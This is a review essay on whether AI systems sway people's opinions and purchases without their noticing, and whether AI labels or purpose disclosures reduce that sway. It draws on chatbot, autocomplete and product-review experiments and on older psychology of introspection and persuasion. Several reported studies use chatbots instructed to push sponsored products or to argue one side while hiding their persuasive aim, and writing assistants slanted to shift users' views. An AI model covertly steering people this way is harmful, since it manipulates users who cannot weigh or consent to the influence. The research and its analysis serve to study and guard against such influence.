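# Unnoticed AI influence, and whether knowing you are talking to an AI changes it

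## What it means for an influence to go unnoticed

AI systems built on large language models, programs that learn from text to produce more of it, now answer shoppers' questions, summarise reviews, finish people's sentences and take part in group chats. Any of these can shift what a person thinks, buys or does. Researchers have measured such shifts in experiments since at least 2023, and they often report that participants did not notice the influence. If that is right, it matters because people who do not know they are being influenced can hardly weigh the influence, resist it or agree to it.

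In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) raise the two questions central to this subject: whether AI influence "operates below the level of conscious recognition", and whether its effects depend on people realising that an AI is there. They were writing about teams, but both questions apply equally to someone shopping or writing alone. Both need to be made more precise before an experiment can answer them.

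### Influence as a difference between groups

In ordinary life, people learn about influence from what others report ("the reviews put me off"). Experimenters can detect influence that people don't report or even notice. They randomly assign people to interact with an AI or not, or with one version of it rather than another, and compare what the groups then think or do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the AI.

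In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. When a chatbot only placed sponsored books first in its list, 26.8 per cent of people picked one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did. The persuasion therefore increased the share choosing a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points.

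That figure describes the group and does not identify whose choices the chatbot changed. Of the 61 in every hundred who chose a sponsored book, up to 27 might have chosen one anyway. If one of those 27 insists that the chatbot made no difference, she may well be right, but if all 61 insisted on this, some of them would be wrong.

Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, raised a related objection to psychologists who study unconscious influence. A difference between averages can come from something that played only a small part in each person's choice. Suppose people judge whether a word is good or bad, and something they saw earlier makes them slightly faster or slower. Their verdicts may still rest on reasons they could state, and if they never mention the earlier stimulus, perhaps it was not worth mentioning. The objection is strongest against small effects, such as a shift of two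 or three points on a hundred-point opinion scale, which a clear-headed person might leave out when explaining their opinion. A shift of 34 people in a hundred is too large to dismiss this way.

### Three things a person may or may not know

Identity awareness is knowing that the other party, or the author of a text, is an AI. Purpose awareness is knowing that the AI is slanted or trying to bring about a particular result. Influence awareness is knowing that the AI has changed one's judgement or behaviour. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

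A shopper who asks a store's chatbot for a good novel has only identity awareness if she knows it is a chatbot but not that it favours a sponsor. She walks away thinking the choice was all her own.

Her neighbour has purpose awareness only. He gets a friendly message from a campaign for a new bypass and sees at once that the campaign wants his support. He assumes a volunteer wrote the message and thinks it had no effect on him, but an AI wrote it, and he is less opposed to the bypass than he was that morning.

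A third person argues about school uniforms on a forum and afterwards says, correctly, that another poster changed her mind. She assumes the poster was a parent with no agenda. She has influence awareness, but she doesn't know that the poster was an AI or that someone had set it up to argue one side.

People can also feel an influence and still be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a 2026 study of personalised AI arguments, participants were not explicitly told when the AI was using their personal details in its arguments. They reported feeling more influenced when it did, yet their rankings of the options still shifted.

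Researchers do not always distinguish between these kinds of awareness. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI that kept suggesting slanted sentences. The writers read the suggestions and decided what to do with each one. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence. Bhat and colleagues describe this kind of influence as operating "below conscious recognition", which here means that the writers lacked influence awareness. Yan and colleagues use nearly the same words about an experiment with hidden AI teammates, but they measured whether participants could tell who was human. A participant in that experiment could feel that an argumentative teammate had soured the discussion, and so be aware of the influence, while believing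 that the teammate was a person.

### Subliminal influence is something else

"Subliminal" comes from the Latin for "below the threshold". In psychology it describes a stimulus that a person does not consciously perceive at all. *From Subliminality, to the Unconscious Mind*, a review of the field, says images are typically flashed for a sixtieth of a second, and in some reports for as little as a 144th. Experimenters often follow the flash with a second image, called a mask, which keeps the viewer from making out the first.

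A fairly strict way to check that a stimulus is invisible is to make people guess what they saw. In *Electrocortical signatures of attentional bias toward subliminal and supraliminal socially negative words*, 22 students had to decide whether a pair of words included a negative one. When the words stayed up for half a second, the students were right 88 per cent of the time. At 20 milliseconds they were right 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

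Almost none of the evidence on AI is about anything like this. The shopper can read every word of the chatbot's recommendation, and the writer sees each suggestion on the screen. But they miss that the words have changed their judgement, or that somebody chose the words for that purpose. "Unnoticed influence" here means influence by something in plain view that the person does not recognise as having changed them.

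The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", but scholars disagree about how broadly to read that phrase. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) sets out a narrow and a broad reading, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes up. The narrow reading requires that the person be unaware of the stimulus itself. The broad one requires only that the person is likely to miss the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effect on their decisions and beliefs. Nearly every experiment on AI influence would fall outside the narrow reading but within the broad one. The broad reading might cover too much, since few people could explain how a good advertisement works on them. It also doesn't mention whether people know that they are dealing with an AI.

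The distinction also affects how seriously to take the evidence, because subliminal influence is disputed. *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I* reports studies in which people showed physiological and behavioural responses to masked stimuli only on trials where they had consciously perceived something. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) argues that a recent warning about AI agents that negotiate rests on weak psychology. The warning cites a well-known 1996 experiment by the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues, in which people walked more slowly down a corridor after doing a word puzzle containing terms about old age. Participants could read those words, so the experiment did not test subliminal influence in the strict sense.

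None of this counts against unnoticed influence. The commentary *Definitely maybe* argues that the mind's responses to stimuli it never perceives are only a part, perhaps a small part, of what it does without awareness, and that anyone interested in unconscious processes has to study the rest too.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers have to ask people whether they noticed an influence, because people can correctly report what was on the screen without knowing that it affected them. The answers are only as good as the questions, and Stafford uses Bargh's corridor experiment as a cautionary case. To show that the effect was unconscious, the experimenters questioned a separate group of 19 people, about half of whom had seen the words about old age. As far as Stafford could tell, they never asked anyone directly whether the words might affect walking speed. Even answers to a direct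 question would have been open to doubt, since people may deny an influence that they are embarrassed to admit or that doesn't fit their idea of what should influence a person.

For identity awareness the usual question is who the partner was. Yan and colleagues had participants mark each teammate as human, AI or "not sure", and turned the answers into a detection index:

share of AI teammates correctly called AI + share of human teammates correctly called human − 1

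Someone who calls everybody human gets every human right and every AI wrong, and scores zero, the same as guessing. (The researchers adjust the shares slightly so that the sum works for teams with no AI or no other human.) They count "not sure" as an error, so a participant who has no idea about either teammate scores as badly as one who is confidently wrong about both. A low average on this index can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as deception. Participants are also asked at the end, and the question itself may make them suspect an AI when they hadn't before.

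Researchers measure purpose awareness by asking people whether the AI was biased. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether people had noticed any steering, then asked those who had to name the favoured products. Each person's score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The sales-talk group averaged 17.9 per cent. The average was low mainly because only 22.3 per cent of the group reported any bias; those who did were right about the products 80.1 per cent of the time.

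Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked a softer version of the question in an experiment on slanted autocomplete. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most people who saw the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced. This is weaker evidence that the influence went unnoticed than it looks, because people who already share a view, or have just come to share it, tend to find an argument for it balanced. The researchers also asked directly whether the assistant had influenced people's thinking, and most said no.

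Influence awareness is the hardest to measure, because the researcher needs to know how far each person's opinion really moved. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, then either an AI summary of the reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then whichever was left. Participants rated the product after each stage, which showed how far each source had shifted the rating, and at the end they ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about 28 per cent of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had shifted their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 per cent.

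This suggests that people may underrate the AI, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and "helpful" does not mean the same as "influential". Participants also put the reviews first in the great majority of cases, so most mismatches were bound to fall on that side, including any caused by noise in a five-point rating.

### Telling some people and not others

If people who spot an AI are less swayed by it than people who do not, knowing may protect them, or they may have been warier or more attentive to begin with and so harder to sway anyway. People's reactions to an AI may also affect whether they spot it. For example, someone who finds a teammate irritating may decide for that reason that it must be a machine. Measuring awareness after the event, as Yan and colleagues did, does not rule out any of these explanations.

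Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what people are told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did this with 1,500 British adults. Each person gave their opinion of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for the policy, and then gave their opinion again. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw no notice, another saw an identity disclosure, which was a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw that label and a purpose disclosure. The purpose disclosure quoted the bot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its persuasive aim. The server running the bot did not receive the group assignments, so the bot could not adjust to them. Any difference between the groups in how far opinions moved must therefore come from the notices.

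A notice may not make people more aware that they are talking to an AI, because they may overlook it or already know. In this experiment, 97.8 per cent of those who saw only the label remembered it afterwards, so few overlooked it. But in every group, including the one with no label, 98 or 99 per cent said that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Comparing the first two groups therefore shows what a label adds for people who already know, not what happens when someone who thought they were talking to a person finds out otherwise. To study that, researchers need a comparison group that does not know it is talking to an AI.

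### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In many disclosure experiments, researchers report that a label made no statistically significant difference. Readers easily take this to mean that the label did nothing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this kind of misreading among the most widespread in science.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a new tram line and shifts opinion by 10 points out of 100. Two teams test whether an AI label weakens this effect, one with 80 people and the other with 2,000, and each team shows the label to half its participants. Both find a shift of 9 points with the label and 10 without, and neither difference is statistically significant. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the small team's 90 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit its data, runs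 from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6. The small team has therefore learned very little about the label's effect. The large team's interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of half a point, so that team can rule out a big effect in either direction.

An equivalence test formalizes that difference. Before looking at the data, the researchers fix the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points either way. They then test whether they can rule out both a drop and a rise of more than 3 points. If they can, the label's effect is too small to matter by that standard. A quick check is whether the whole 90 per cent interval lies between −3 and +3, which is true for the large team but not the small one.

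The conclusion depends on the limit chosen. Someone who thinks that 2 points would matter should call even the large trial inconclusive. This is why *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard primer, recommends setting the limits in advance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set that threshold at 3.7 points. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label, so a label that removed over a quarter of the effect could still have counted as making no practical difference. The interval is more informative than the threshold. It runs from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label removed at most about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

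Salvi and colleagues gave some of their book buyers "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning. The share of these buyers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than among buyers who got neither, but the difference was not statistically significant. Going by the reported standard errors, the data fit anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to make such warnings worthwhile.

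## Why people might miss an AI's influence, and why knowing might not help

Most of the theory behind these experiments is older than chatbots. Psychologists developed it by studying shoppers, students and patients, and it is specific enough to predict what effect an AI label or warning should have.

### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

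Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by recalling how they reached it, though it may feel to them like looking inward. Someone might therefore say they liked a pair of stockings for its sheerness, even if its place on the table influenced them, because sheerness is a more plausible reason.

If that is right, an outsider who knows only the bare facts should guess just as well. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a job applicant's file. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or would later meet the participant reading the file. Participants judged the applicant and said how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would sway a judgement. For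 judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much participants liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, but fewer people know that readers tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

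Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people are aware of an influence only if they can report it more accurately than an outsider could guess it. A book buyer who says a chatbot probably swayed her does not meet this standard if anyone who had read a description of the chatbot would have said the same.

The evidence has weak points, and Nisbett and Wilson listed several themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have affected the choice only in combination with reasons they could state. Other psychologists later reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that participants had access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible and has few rivals, as when someone dislikes a stranger for hitting him. By the same reasoning, a person persuaded by a chatbot's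 startling statistic should be able to say so, but she should be much worse at noticing the effect of the order in which it listed her options, or of a drawback it didn't mention.

People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed with one another, and added a fourth student whom they had secretly given arguments for the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered well. Those who had switched sides remembered having opposed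 busing all along, and no student reported that the discussion had changed his position.

Of the older findings, this is the closest to a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The students heard every argument, and some nodded along. They lacked purpose awareness because they did not know the experimenters had planted the fourth student, and influence awareness because they had lost track of their original opinions.

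### Seeing bias in other people

A reader who accepts all this may still think it applies mainly to other people. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how prone they and the average American were to eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but remained, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the average classmate. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found a similar pattern.

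Vanity alone does not explain these answers. The students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking, which are failings that are hard to overlook in oneself. Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot partly to the weight people give to introspection. They look inward for signs of bias, but bias often leaves none they could find. People also tend to believe that they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is biased.

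Nearly everyone might therefore believe a general notice such as "AI can influence your opinions" and still be unaffected by it, because each reader would apply it to other people. Pronin and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave people who had rated themselves above average a description of how the bias toward such ratings could have affected them, and the participants insisted that their ratings were accurate.

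### Good manners towards machines

Neither theory depends on who does the influencing. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass wrote specifically about computers in *The Media Equation* (1996), arguing that people treat them by the rules they use for other people, even while knowing that a computer has no feelings. In one of their best-known experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Yan and colleagues cite later research on politeness, reciprocity and turn-taking to explain why an AI teammate's manner should affect a group.

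B. J. Fogg and Nass then tested whether flattery from a computer works on people who know it is empty. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes their 1997 experiment. Participants played a guessing game with a computer, which gave some of them bland feedback and others praise. The researchers told one praised group that the praise reflected their performance, and repeatedly told another that it was unrelated to how they played. Compared with people who got bland feedback, those who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, rated their own play higher and thought the computer was more competent.

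Requarth concludes that knowing about flattery does not inoculate anyone against it. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that knowing does not remove the whole effect. It had only 41 participants across the three groups, too few to show that empty praise works as well as praise people believe in, so knowing may have removed part of the effect. Every participant also knew that the other party was a computer, and this was not enough to prevent the effect either.

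### What it takes to undo an influence

Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people who knew about an influence would correct for it, so the effect of position on shoppers' choices would disappear if shoppers knew about it. Seventeen years later, Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) challenged that assumption. They argued that to undo an unwanted influence on their judgement, people must notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust. Failure at any of these steps is enough to leave the judgement distorted. If seven in ten people managed each step, and the steps were independent, only about 24 in a hundred would manage all four.

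Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns the step of noticing an influence, and experience may not make that step easier. Requarth describes a study in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the features of the house.

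People who notice an influence may not care to resist it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants made choices with help from sources openly marked with their reliability. Sources marked as 50 per cent reliable still swayed them. Participants knew this, and correctly reported a stronger influence when more of these sources agreed with their choice. They stayed biased anyway, perhaps because resisting took effort and the bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Their accurate reports fit poorly with Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about whether people can tell what influences them, but awareness still did not remove the bias. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* similarly argues that people need motivation, awareness and skill together to keep prejudice from affecting their behaviour.

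The direction and size of an influence are even harder to judge. Econlib (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of attempts to warn people about biases, in which awareness sometimes removed the bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes had no effect. Overcorrection appeared in priming studies, where experimenters bring an idea to mind and look for its effect on a later judgement. People primed to think of kindness usually judged a stranger to be kinder, but when they realised that something arbitrary had prompted the thought, they judged him less kind than they otherwise would have.

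Econlib suggests that an economist might see a mixture of under- and overcorrection as a point in favour of human rationality. That would be reasonable if only the average mattered, but errors that cancel out on average still leave individuals with the wrong correction. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a bypass by 12 points on average, but has no effect on Ann and moves Ben by 24. Both learn the average and subtract 12. An experimenter would find that the warning had removed the chatbot's average effect, yet Ann is now 12 points below the opinion she would have held without the chatbot, and Ben is 12 points above his. Neither could have done better, because people can't observe what they would have thought without the conversation.

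People who know how much to correct for an influence may still be unable to do it. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, illustrates this with a trick question. Readers add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the result as a year, say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it, and then estimate the true date. Their estimates shift towards the year they got from their phone number, although nobody believes it has anything to do with Attila.

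The timing of a warning seems to matter. Fitzsimons et al. (2002), in *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice*, discuss research showing that people who judge by how easily something comes to mind rely on that ease less if they learn beforehand that it is a poor guide. If they learn this only after they have felt the ease, it still affects their judgement. If the same holds for AI, a warning before a conversation should reduce the AI's influence more than a debriefing afterwards.

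### Advisers who declare an interest

Researchers observed these conditions long before chatbots, in studies of advisers who stand to gain from their advice. Regulators often require such advisers to disclose the conflict of interest and leave clients to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally discount it too little.

Cain's dissertation offers several reasons. People tend to think of a biased expert as a liar, so they underestimate how biased an honest one can be without realising it. They also make exceptions for their own advisers. Patients who agree that gifts from drug companies might sway doctors can seldom imagine their own doctor being swayed. And people who do adjust for bias start from the advice itself and adjust too little, as people do with the phone number.

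Disclosure also led some advisers to exaggerate more, either to compensate because they expected clients to discount their advice or because they felt the clients had been fairly warned. A chatbot running on fixed instructions would not react this way, but the company that writes the instructions could.

Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure works well, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that it works best where experimenters make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. This objection may also apply to experiments with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed their chatbot's purpose in a notice that quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide that purpose, and few companies would volunteer such damaging information.

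### Recognising persuasion, and resenting it

Besides helping people correct for influence, knowledge might protect them by changing how they interpret attempts to persuade them. In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), consumers cope with these attempts by drawing on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself, including which tactics exist, how they work and when they are fair. Once someone recognises a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment on a coat until they remember that the assistant earns a commission and start to see the compliment as part of a sale.

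The customer can give the compliment less weight, or start looking for what the assistant has left out, without knowing how much the compliment has influenced her. This makes her task easier than the one Wilson and Brekke describe, if she recognises the tactic in time. She may also decide that the coat suits her anyway, because coping, as Friestad and Wright use the term, does not have to mean resisting.

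According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966), people who believe that someone is threatening their freedom to think or act as they like become motivated to restore it, sometimes by thinking or doing the opposite of what is urged. Reactance can therefore cancel or even reverse an influence in a person who doesn't know whether it worked on her. But it can push her away from good advice as readily as from bad. Researchers usually measure reactance by people's anger and the counterarguments they think of, and both should increase after a disclosure that works through reactance.

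### What a label or a warning should do

An identity label tells people only who or what they are dealing with. If they already know, it adds nothing, and under all these theories it should change little. If they have mistaken an AI for a person, the label gives them new information, which might make them trust the text more if they think machines are impartial, or less if they think machines are unreliable. An average effect near zero could therefore hide changes in both directions.

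People who are told an AI's purpose learn that somebody wants a particular result, which is the knowledge the persuasion knowledge model requires. They also learn which way to adjust their judgment and may gain a reason to do so. Disclosing the purpose should therefore have more effect than an identity label, unless the purpose was already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their experiment around this contrast.

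Neither notice shows people how much their opinions have changed. If they try to correct for the influence, many will probably correct too little and others too much. A notice given after the conversation will probably work least well, because by then people may remember their new opinion as the one they started with, as the students who discussed busing did.

### Were people really unaware?

Psychologists have disputed the evidence for unnoticed influence since they began collecting it. In the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters found that people asked to say words aloud would say more plural nouns if someone murmured "good" after each plural, and reported that the speakers did not notice the connection. According to Nisbett and Wilson, critics then questioned participants at greater length and found that everyone who had learned to say more plurals knew about the connection. Defenders replied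 that the questioning itself might have given participants the idea.

Ben Newell and David Shanks made the most thorough version of the critics' case in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They set out four criteria for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, so that embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter does not distort the answers. It should be relevant, covering the information that drove the behaviour. It should be immediate, given during the behaviour or straight after it, before people forget. And it should be sensitive, providing the same cues people had when they made the choice. A study that fails any of these criteria can make people look unaware when they are not, and Newell and Shanks argue that much of the best-known research fails at least one.

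The stockings study looks weakest on relevance. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen later items. A shopper who does that prefers the last pair because she sees no later pair to replace it. She can truthfully deny that she chose it for its position, and might have described her method well if an interviewer had asked about it. Gawronski (2019) finds a related mistake in research on implicit attitudes, where psychologists have inferred that people are unaware of their attitudes from tests that never asked them.

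Some of the effects have also been hard to reproduce. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated Bargh's corridor experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, words about old age no longer slowed people down. In a follow-up, people walked more slowly only if the experimenter had been led to expect it. Shanks and colleagues ran nine experiments on the claim that thinking about professors improves scores in a general-knowledge quiz, and found no evidence for it. In 2018, more than twenty laboratories repeated a classic study by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, in which hostile words affected people's impressions of a stranger, and together found almost no effect. That result also weakens Wilson and Brekke's case, because their examples of overcorrection come from similar research.

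The second criticism applies less to the experiments on AI than the first does. Many of them use large samples, and their effects do not depend on an experimenter timing people by hand. But a single question at the end of a survey about whether the assistant influenced one's thinking does poorly on Newell and Shanks's criteria. It comes late, it invites people to defend their independence, and it may not be about what influenced them. A person who found three of the assistant's points convincing might answer "no, I made up my own mind", meaning that she weighed the points and agreed.

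### Perhaps the arguments were good

She might also be right. A chatbot that gives people true, relevant facts they had not heard should change some minds, and explaining those changes requires no hidden process. On this view, it would be unsurprising if an AI label made no difference, because who makes an argument does not affect whether it is sound.

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose can change how much its facts should persuade a reader. Suppose that ten facts bear on whether to build the bypass. Eight favour it if it is a good idea, and four if it is a bad one. An undecided reader hears three facts, all favourable. If she assumes that the chatbot picked them at random, this result is 14 times as likely if the bypass is a good idea as if it is a bad one, so she should now be about 93 per cent confident that it is a good idea. If she then learns that the chatbot was looking only for favourable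 facts, she should go back to 50 per cent, because it could have found three in either case. Learning only that the speaker is a machine should not alter her estimate, unless she thinks that machines select their facts differently from people.

A perfectly reasonable listener would therefore ignore the identity label but take the purpose disclosure into account. The persuasion knowledge model predicts the same pattern, so an experiment that finds it cannot show which explanation is right. If people were still somewhat persuaded after a full disclosure, that would not prove they had failed to correct themselves. Some real facts are stronger evidence than others, and evidence that the bypass would halve road deaths is worth something even from a campaigner.

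The example also shows that a chatbot can use good arguments and still influence someone without her noticing. Before the disclosure, the reader weighs the three facts sensibly and could name them as her reasons, but she cannot see the seven that the chatbot left out. The good-arguments explanation works less well when there is no argument to weigh, as with the order of a list or praise that people know to be empty. It also does not explain why the students who changed their minds about busing could not remember what they had thought two weeks earlier.

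## Experiments in which people know they are using AI but miss its slant

In one group of experiments, participants know they are using an AI but aren't told that the researchers have given it a slant. The researchers then check whether participants' judgements change, whether they notice the slant, and whether they realise that their judgements have changed. Participants already have identity awareness, so the experiments test for the other two kinds, purpose awareness and influence awareness.

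### A writing assistant with opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a five-sentence post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested continuations as they typed. The researchers made the assistant favour social media for half of these writers and criticise it for the other half, partly by inserting an instruction into the model's input just before the writer's latest sentence. The instruction asked for a sentence on why social media is good (or bad), so the suggestions kept supporting the assigned view even when the writer had argued the opposite.

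The researchers paid 500 other people to judge the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since accepting suggestions is a quick way to finish a paid task. People who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned about half as far. People also wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

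The assistants changed writers' opinions less than they changed their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

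Most writers did not report a slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose own view matched the assistant's denied that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30 per cent denied this, but more than half called the suggestions balanced. Thirty-four per cent of the writers who shared the assistant's view agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", as did about 20 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

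The researchers sorted people into these two camps by asking them, after the task, what they had thought before it. The assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Like the students who discussed busing, some writers seem to have remembered a new opinion as an old one. The assistant had therefore probably changed the minds of some people who appeared to have agreed with it all along.

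### Slanted autocomplete on contested policies

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people and preregistered both, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, as Dolan describes it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of AI-written arguments for testing and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to make the researchers' interest less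 obvious.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then randomly assigned each one to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. They leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms, and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which carries Cornell University's announcement of the study. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

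On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who did not. In the second experiment, those who wrote alone held the same views as they had weeks earlier. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

The researchers expected warnings and debriefings to help, because both have protected people against misinformation in other studies. In the second experiment they therefore warned some people before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who received neither. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised" by this.

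Accounts differ on what the warning said. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, recalls telling people to be careful because the AI was biased, but the magazine describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares it to the standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes gives a writer no reason to adjust in one direction rather than the other. A warning about bias is more useful, but Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting an influence also require people to know its direction and size.

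The result is also consistent with the warning having reduced the effect slightly. Suppose that the second experiment had four equal groups of about 274 people (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed), and that individual changes had a standard deviation of one point. If the warned and unwarned groups moved equally far, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.14 points on either side of zero. That would rule out the warning having removed half the effect, but not a quarter of it.

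### Does writing an opinion make people hold it?

The researchers suspect that slanted autocomplete changes people's minds by getting them to write the view it favors themselves. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations, all from older psychology. Someone who has just written an essay against fracking without believing it may feel uncomfortable and change her opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). If she had no firm opinion, she may infer one from what she wrote, much as an onlooker would (self-perception). Or the points against fracking may be the ones that come to mind when she takes the survey, because she has just been working on them (biased scanning).

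The group that read a list gives some support to this idea, because they also saw AI-written arguments for testing but their opinions moved less. If people had only been learning good arguments, a list should have taught them as well as autocomplete did. However, the list was not a copy of the autocomplete suggestions, and the researchers describe the two only as similar. Autocomplete also presents arguments one at a time, fitted to the sentence being written, and the writer has to deal with each one, whereas people can skim a list. The autocomplete group may simply have paid more attention.

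The preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed the assistant's influence on users' attitudes partly to people working biased views into their own text. The published abstract is more cautious and concludes only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence.

About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This seems to count against the idea that writing is what matters, but they may have made the suggested points in their own words. They were also probably hard to persuade. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused every suggestion in favour of testing probably included a disproportionate number of people who opposed it.

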